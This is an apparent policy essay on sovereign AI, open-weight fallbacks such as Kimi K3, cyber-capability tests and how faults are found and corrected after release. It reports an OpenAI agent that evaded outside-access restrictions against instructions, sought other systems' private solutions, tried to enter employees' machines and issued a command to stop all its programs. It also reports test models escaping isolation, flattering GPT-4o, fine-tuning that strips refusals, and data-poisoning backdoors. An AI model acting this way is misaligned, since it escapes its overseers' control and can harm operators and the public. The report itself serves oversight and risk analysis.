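Spending is much more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. These totals include money that governments have announced but not spent, so they are a better guide to governments' ambitions than to their capacity.

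About 63% of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. That puts American companies in about half of all the projects, or more if some partners are undisclosed. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama.

More governments are now trying to build models without starting from a foreign one. Models trained from scratch make up about 40% of all model projects, a new high, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds all of them far behind the leading models. Only 9% of the tracked projects collect data. That is surprising if governments mainly want models that work well in their languages, because a shortage of text is a large part of why models do poorly in them, and new text would improve foreign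 models too. A government that wants control of the model has less reason to pay for data that its foreign competitors can also use.

### Why most states cannot keep pace

Woodward and Rogoyski set the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of leading training runs against an opposite trend: better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If a leading run costs F₀ today, the costs after t years are:

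- F₀ · 3.5ᵗ for a run that produces a new leading model;
- F₀ · 2^(−1.5t) for a run that matches today's leading model.

With a starting cost of $100 million, the two quickly move apart.

| Years from now | New leading model | Matching today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $350 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $13 million |
| 3 | $4.3 billion | $4 million |

On these trends, a state with a constant budget keeps improving its models but falls about half a year further behind the leading ones every year. A government that could pay for a leading model today could, in four years, match only a leading model that was by then about two years old. The gap would widen more slowly if chips became cheaper or if the leading companies' spending slowed, which Woodward and Rogoyski think may already have begun to happen.

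Training runs are only part of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much as 180 megawatts of power. Outside the ten largest spenders in the CNAS index, a country's total disclosed investment rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Even with enough money, a country cannot immediately acquire power stations or hire researchers who have trained such a model before.

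Sarvam 105B took an estimated one-ninth of the computation used to train Apertus 70B, yet Sarvam reports that it scored 90.6% on MMLU, the test of exam questions on which Apertus scored 69.6%. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as C ≈ 6 · N · D, where N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of training tokens. Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion weights per token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so C is about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model.

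The gap reappears on harder tests. With access to tools, Sarvam 105B scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to developers' figures that Agarwal and Jain collected. That gap may not matter for translating a form or explaining a pension rule, but it is more important in cyber defence, where attackers may have the newer model.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper forms of control. They estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that domestic computers to run models for essential services cost tens of millions to a few hundred million. Independent testing, including staff, would cost tens of millions a year. India could spend some of that money on the public safety tests in Indian languages that its national models still lack.

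## Kimi K3 and the use of foreign open weights as a fallback

Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model but can download one. After the order against Fable 5 showed how suddenly a government can cut off an API, Woodward and Rogoyski advised states to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They want governments to own the capacity to run the model and to store lawfully obtained weights themselves, because a download site can also become unavailable.

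A strong candidate appeared within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company had published the weights by 27 July. It acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table shows some of the scores from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
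|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

By these figures K3 is about as good as Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic's customers fell back on in June. Moonshot AI ran some of the tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards, and the models often worked with different software tools, so small differences between their scores mean little.

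### What the fallback costs

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 26 times as many as Sarvam 105B, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, so keeping a copy costs almost nothing. Running it is expensive because all the weights have to fit in the chips' memory at once.

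According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), written by the developers of a popular program for running models, K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 of the older B200s. It barely fits into the eight-chip server. Hyperstack got it working on 32 H100 chips, which are older still, for $64 an hour. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. These figures give a rough range for one installation:

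- Renting Hyperstack's 32 chips around the clock costs about $560,000 a year.
- Renting 64 newer chips costs about $2.2 million a year at $4 per chip-hour, the rate that Pegatron's researchers used for B200s.
- Buying 64 chips costs about $2 million to $3 million, if the price per chip is the same as in the 100,000-chip clusters that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

Staff, spare parts and a secure building cost extra, and a second site would double the bill. A state that wants independence also has to buy the machines or rent them domestically. One installation still costs far less than the tens of millions of dollars or more that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a country to spend on running models for all its essential services.

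A fallback model is poor value if it sits idle. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens, but only for busy machines running a coding workload. Moonshot AI's own API charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed, $3 for new input and $15 for output. A ministry could spread the cost by using its copy for routine work every day, which would also confirm that the copy works.

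### Why the switch would not be automatic

Moonshot AI warns that K3's answers may become "highly unstable" if it takes over a session another model began. An organisation that lost its API in the middle of a long task would have to start the task again. Moonshot AI also says that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises operators to write stricter instructions. A ministry that lets K3 change records would do better to use the surrounding software to limit what K3 can do, since a model can ignore a written instruction.

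The state has to store the matching software as well as the weights. According to vLLM, K3 at launch ran only in ready-made software packages that included unfinished versions of some components. Without the right software, a ministry might be unable to start the model in an emergency.

Lawyers should also read K3's licence, because Moonshot AI released the model under its own terms. Its Chinese competitor Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, a short, standard licence that allows almost any use.

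### The British and American assessment

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 shortly after its announcement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July before the weights were public, covers two tests of hacking ability.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

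In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network had no defenders and was designed with a route for the attacker. K3's one success therefore suggests that it can break into small, badly protected networks once somebody gives it a way in, but does not show that it can break into well-defended ones.

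K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. UK AISI and CAISI also note that they switched off the American models' service safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer would not get that ability. In Moonshot AI's own set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about security, Fable 5 handed 13 to a weaker model and refused one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filter caught ten.

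For an attacker without special access, K3 may therefore be more useful than its scores suggest. The same is true for a national cyber agency if a provider's filters keep blocking its attempts to test an attack on its own systems.

Comparing K3 with the very best models also makes it look weaker than most customers would find it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, scored 57%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that report instead of 24%, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, but K3 seems closer to Opus 4.8 than to Mythos.

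### How far behind open models are

Testers often measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by how much earlier the closed model it matches was released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

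Across all subjects, CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Estimates of the gap vary with the tests used. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was only five months behind.

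Public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers cannot train for a test they have never seen, so the second result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that open models can look strong and still generalise less well than closed ones. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but CAISI's figures support it.

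Models also improve unevenly, which a gap measured in months does not show. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will repeat them within the same number of months. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which suggests that it had not caught up by July. The difference might matter to a team looking for unknown flaws, but a ministry that needs its fallback to sort logs or summarise reports would hardly notice it.

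K3 would have been a good substitute during the three weeks without Fable 5, but after a permanent cut-off, a stored copy would fall further behind the newest models every month unless somebody released better open weights.

### How well refusals survive

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by running downloaded weights on servers it controlled, much as a self-hosting ministry would. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

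CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also change them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less, so a ministry that adapts K3 to its own documents could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

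K3's size gives some protection, because retraining 2.8 trillion weights takes far more hardware than most people have. But one well-equipped group could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else to use.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this kind of tampering. Early methods looked promising in their inventors' tests, but Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

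O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The filtering did not make them worse in other subjects.

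Filtering has two important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it. A developer could hardly remove those skills and still sell a good coding model.

### Testing the worst case before release

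Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make them, because it could not withdraw them later. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The team deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattack, the two fields that worried it most. It then compared the altered models with two reference points:

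- OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3.
- Open-weight models that anyone could already download. Gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better in biology but did not substantially raise the level of what was available.

OpenAI released the models partly because of these results. The test is much more informative than asking an unmodified model harmful questions, because it accounts for attackers removing the model's refusals. But CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its refusals.

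But it replaces withdrawal only if the prediction holds for as long as people keep copies. Better tools or training methods may make the same weights more capable in two years, when OpenAI can no longer act. The comparison with existing open models has another weakness. If each developer may add a little to what is already public, many small steps can add up to a dangerous ability that no single release is responsible for. Comparing the model with a fixed risk level avoids that problem and is the better reason to trust OpenAI's decision.

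### What an operator can learn about foreign weights

Weights are only numbers, so they cannot send data to China by themselves, despite a common worry that Chinese models might. A model on an air-gapped machine also has no network connection to send data over. The software around the weights needs more care, because vLLM's command for starting K3 includes a setting that lets the server run code supplied with the model. An operator can read that code before using it, but nobody can check the model's 2.8 trillion weights by reading them.

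Political bias is fairly easy to find if the operator knows what to ask. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that censorship in DeepSeek's models could pose risks to developers and users. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model, and found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish ministry might notice little censorship, but a Singaporean one that serves the public in Chinese would have a serious problem. Each operator has to test in the languages it will use.

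Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and reported the results in *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025). About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained no sensitive terms, compared with 27% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An operator who tested only the model's answers to political questions would have missed this increase. CrowdStrike suggested that it was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line.

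A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is harder to find because it appears only in response to a trigger that the operator doesn't know. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. An outsider, and not only the developer, could therefore plant a backdoor by putting that many documents on the web, where they might be collected as training data.

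Having the weights does help in searching for a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor and show unusual internal patterns when the trigger appears. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models, but the largest had about 14 billion weights, and K3 has about 200 times as many. If a scan of K3 found nothing, a simple backdoor would be less likely, but the model could still have a subtle one, such as a slight tendency to overlook certain flaws when reviewing code.

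The operator of a foreign open-weight model can therefore learn more about its possible hidden behaviour than the Pentagon could learn about Claude's from test prompts alone. A user of Apertus can learn still more, because they can also inspect the training data. A sensible precaution is to avoid using K3 for tasks where one bad answer could do great harm, or to have a model from another country check its answers.

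CAISI also tested for a more immediate danger, prompt injection through emails and other documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks designed specifically for it better than other open models did, but less well than the American closed models.

### The dispute over Chinese open weights in Washington

K3 also revived a debate about whether the US should use Chinese models at all. In July, the US government was considering restricting access to Chinese open weights, according to reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Two groups of companies objected within days.

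On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the commerce secretary and the White House science and technology director on behalf of 179 founders and companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator. The association argued that American developers need good domestic open models and continued access to foreign ones. It wanted rules to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, not on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that an entity in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but not for public weights that an American company runs itself.

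Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others published a joint statement that made a security argument. The companies wrote that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Some of the signatories also had a financial interest. As Singh points out in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model.

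The leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement as first published. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite case with officials that same week. Both companies compete with K3, which costs less, but there is also a serious safety argument for their position. Its main point, which AISI also makes although it sells no models, is that once a model's weights are public, the developer can never again monitor, repair or withdraw it. Clark had written on 20 July that the gap between models someone can control and models nobody can control was shrinking.

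A former State Department official gave another reason in Just Security, arguing that Chinese developers test their models less rigorously than American developers do and publish less about them. The official also blamed the US government, which tested DeepSeek-R1 through CAISI within a week of its release but kept the results to itself.

A ban would do little against the danger that AISI describes. Criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies of K3, and most of the companies that obeyed would have no wish to misuse it. A ban could still reduce casual misuse if it stopped American cloud companies from offering the model to anyone with a credit card.

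The Little Tech Association's distinction is useful because running the weights domestically removes the foreign company's access to data and its power to cut off service. But any hidden behaviour in the model would be the same on an American server as on a Chinese one. A rule requiring testing before use in critical systems would address that risk more directly than a ban on downloads.

The dispute had produced no reported ban by mid-November. On 17 November Singh wrote that American policymakers had been discussing restrictions since K3's launch and that Chinese developers still feared them. A source at one Chinese laboratory thought Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy the models, because removing them from the internet would be difficult.

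The US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect two days later, may have more influence on the next open models. Singh cites an estimate that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If the rule works, Chinese companies will find it harder to train a successor to K3.

### China's own controls

The Chinese government may also limit the supply. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model falls under the draft if it meets any one of three conditions:

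- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's ten best by some recognised measure, which could be general ability, safety or even how much people use it.

K3 exceeds the second threshold. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, so a government that has downloaded K3 can keep it. However, Moonshot AI might need a licence to publish a successor. Developers could respond by releasing large models before the rule becomes final, or by designing new ones with slightly fewer than two trillion weights. According to ChinaTalk, exporters had to start registering such transfers immediately, before the rule was final.

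The public could comment until 15 November. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs and apps. Foreign customers could still rent the best Chinese models but might no longer be able to download them, leaving them as dependent on a Chinese provider as Anthropic's customers were on an American one.

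Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski warned that governments should not count on any particular open model remaining available. A state that wants a fallback therefore has good reason to download K3 and the software to run it now, and to add strong open models from other countries as they appear.

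## Faults found after release and who could correct them

A government that stores a copy of Kimi K3 also stores any undiscovered faults in it. Developers test models before release, but some faults show up only in ordinary use, and most misuse begins after release. How well anyone can respond depends on who can see the problem and who controls the copies. This section compares four cases: an espionage campaign that used Claude, a faulty update to ChatGPT, an unreliable agent inside OpenAI, and an image model whose weights anyone could download.

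### The espionage campaign on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding tool. The activity was part of the campaign against about thirty organisations that Woodward and Rogoyski cite as evidence of how AI is changing cyberattacks. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyberattacks.

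Because the group worked through Anthropic's service, Anthropic's investigators could reconstruct much of the campaign from their own records. They saw which companies and government agencies the group had targeted, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. They also found that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack and left most of the rest to Claude, which sometimes invented results. A targeted company would have seen only what happened on its own network.

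It is unclear how long the group went unnoticed. Anthropic's full report gives no start date, but the company admits that the group avoided detection long enough to launch its campaign and was eventually detected because of its sustained activity. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, the group went unnoticed for about two weeks at most, though the entry may rely on Anthropic's account.

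The detection came too late for some victims. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the victims had to do that themselves.

Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify that December because of its central role in detecting and disrupting the activity. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could compare the summary with the full report, but they could not check either against the records.

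If GTG-1002 had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no provider would have seen the campaign or had accounts to close. The targets might still have caught it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But a bank that found an intruder would not have known about the other targets, so it could not have warned them. The group would also have had to use a weaker model, since open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks.

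### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI caused the next fault itself, in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. People often rate answers more highly for agreeing with them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

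The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. OpenAI corrected it within a week:

- On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing the update, and by Friday every user had it.
- By Sunday, feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced the flattery quickly.
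- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had missed the fault because it had no test for flattery before release. The update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let such problems block a release.

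OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, but an operator with a fixed copy of the older version would have avoided the episode. It would also have lost nothing that week, since OpenAI fixed the problem by returning everyone to that version. Over time, though, a fixed copy falls further behind. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. An operator that never changed its launch copy would have missed all five and kept any faults they repaired.

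An operator that had installed the flattering version would have kept it until its staff noticed the flattery or read about it. It could easily have gone back to the old version if it had saved the weights. Noticing the problem might have been harder, particularly if the operator tested new versions by asking employees which one they preferred, a method that had already misled OpenAI. Waiting two weeks before installing the update would have worked better, but waiting helps only if other people use the new version first, and it is dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw.

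### OpenAI's long-running agent

An agent acts as well as answers, so it can do damage before anyone reads its output. In 2026 OpenAI tried out a model that can work alone for very long periods, the same model that it says disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave only some staff access and monitored the model's use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong.

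In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's rules called for posting on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted its results there. OpenAI could stop the model and quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it.

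In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. Many safety controls check each action separately, then allow it, block it or ask the user. Each step in such an attempt can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. An agent that works for days therefore needs a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it.

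OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. That rating seems generous, because in one missed case the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented this. A command like that could shut down a public service if it ran on a ministry's live systems.

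OpenAI does not give a detection rate or say how long the pause lasted. Staff had regained limited access several weeks before OpenAI published the post, and OpenAI reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since then.

If other organisations had held the weights, OpenAI's pause would have affected only its own copy. Each of the others would have had to discover the behaviour and decide to stop. A capable operator could build a similar monitor, since the monitor works from the record of the agent's actions and does not require control over the model's training. Improving the model's memory for instructions is harder because it requires retraining. Platforms that only record an agent's actions for later review would not have stopped the post on GitHub.

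### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image model, trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion online images and their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in the index. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he describes comparing the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and using classifiers to find more. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

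Thiel could make this search because LAION-5B was public. A provider's logs would not have helped, since they record how people use a model, not the data it was trained on. Openness helped people find the fault but not correct it. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the index, took it offline immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. Developers can use the cleaned index for new models, but the change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5.

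Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of the model for download, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) republished. The New York company Runway had the main copy on its account at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed it in late August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

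Copies stayed available on the same site:

- A community account had a copy that it last updated on 7 September 2024, shortly after the removal. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed the figure 2.36 million beside it, apparently the number of downloads.
- Apple's converted version, Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, was still listed in September 2025.
- An archive page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026 and linked to a file that it described as identical to Runway's original.
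- Another copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026 with a note that its publisher had no connection to Runway.

After the removal, most users had to do little more than download the model from a different address. In the forum post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised people to use another copy. Hugging Face could also have removed the other copies on its site, which would have made the model harder to find, but it could not have removed those on private computers.

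Nobody has measured how much harm those copies have done. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, recorded 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that the spread of open-source video models may have contributed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still images, so it does not directly explain the rise, and the totals also depend on where the charity's analysts look. But the increase makes it more important to find this kind of fault before release, since later corrections reach so few copies.

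### Where central hosting saves time

| Case | Who found the problem | How long correction took | With self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 on Claude | Anthropic, from activity on its service | Ten days of investigation and account closures; start date unknown | No accounts to close; only the targets could notice |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Users and OpenAI, after release | About five days from first release to full rollback | Older copies unaffected; updated copies faulty until each operator acted |
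| OpenAI's long-running agent | OpenAI, in monitored internal use | Not published | Each operator would need its own monitor and its own decision to pause |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Outside researchers, from public training data | Eight months until Runway removed its copy | Weights were already public, and copies remain available |

A correction takes effect only after someone notices the problem, someone decides to act, and the repair reaches the copies in use. Central hosting saves the most time in the last step. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas Runway could not have replaced the copies that people had already downloaded.

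Central hosting helps much less with the decision to correct a fault. Runway could have deleted its own copy on the day Thiel published, but it took eight months for reasons unrelated to hosting. OpenAI's testers warned it before the GPT-4o release, and it decided not to act on the warning. When a provider ignores a fault, every customer is left with it, while an independent operator can at least stop using the model or limit what it does.

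The evidence needed to find a fault depends on the type of fault. Anthropic needed records of customers' activity to find GTG-1002, while Thiel needed the training data. For GPT-4o, records were less useful than having people read the answers carefully, and an operator can arrange such reading itself.

### The limits of central monitoring

GTG-1002 is the best argument for central monitoring, and a provider can learn even more by comparing many such cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest more in how they organised the AI's work than in technical skill, and it changed its classifiers accordingly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators also connected several criminals with different tools to one extortion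 operation, which a single victim company could hardly have done.

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. If it closes an attacker's account, the attacker can move to a downloaded model, and Anthropic will not know whether the attack continued. Even on a monitored service, misuse can last for weeks. One criminal stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key presumably makes an attacker harder to spot, because the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer.

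Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Anthropic credits its stronger safeguards for the absence of cyberattacks using these models, and they probably helped. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

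Monitoring also exposes customers' data. An Associated Press article noted that the report included snippets of prompts from people who had misused Claude. Few people will object to Anthropic reading those, but it needs the same kind of access to investigate an innocent customer whose activity looks suspicious. The records may also contain other people's secrets. GTG-1002 used Claude to sort stolen data, so some of the victims' data passed through Anthropic's systems. A ministry that keeps its prompts on its own systems avoids this exposure but gives up the chance that a provider will notice an intruder using its account.

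A provider's mistake can reach all its users at once. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A government can also use a provider's central control over its model for its own purposes, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

Spreading users among many independent operators can make serious faults more frequent, but each fault affects fewer people. It does not necessarily reduce the average number of people affected. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of a serious fault. With one provider, there is a 2% chance that everyone gets a faulty model. With 100 independent operators of equal size, the chance that at least one has a fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, but each fault affects only 1% of users. In both cases, an average of 2% of users get a faulty model. Each independent operator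 also has to find and repair its own faults.

That calculation assumes the operators' faults are unrelated. If all 100 operators download the same weights, they share any fault in those weights, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, and nobody can fix every copy at once. Independent hosting therefore protects people from a shared fault only if operators use different models or install updates at different times.

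### When the provider's own agents cause harm

Providers do not always contain their own models either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that said the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They also mention an August BBC report that Meta said its AI had hacked another company.

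In their view, much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, while regulators focus on the terms of public release. Any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a leading model, which weakens the argument that only a large provider can run a capable model safely.

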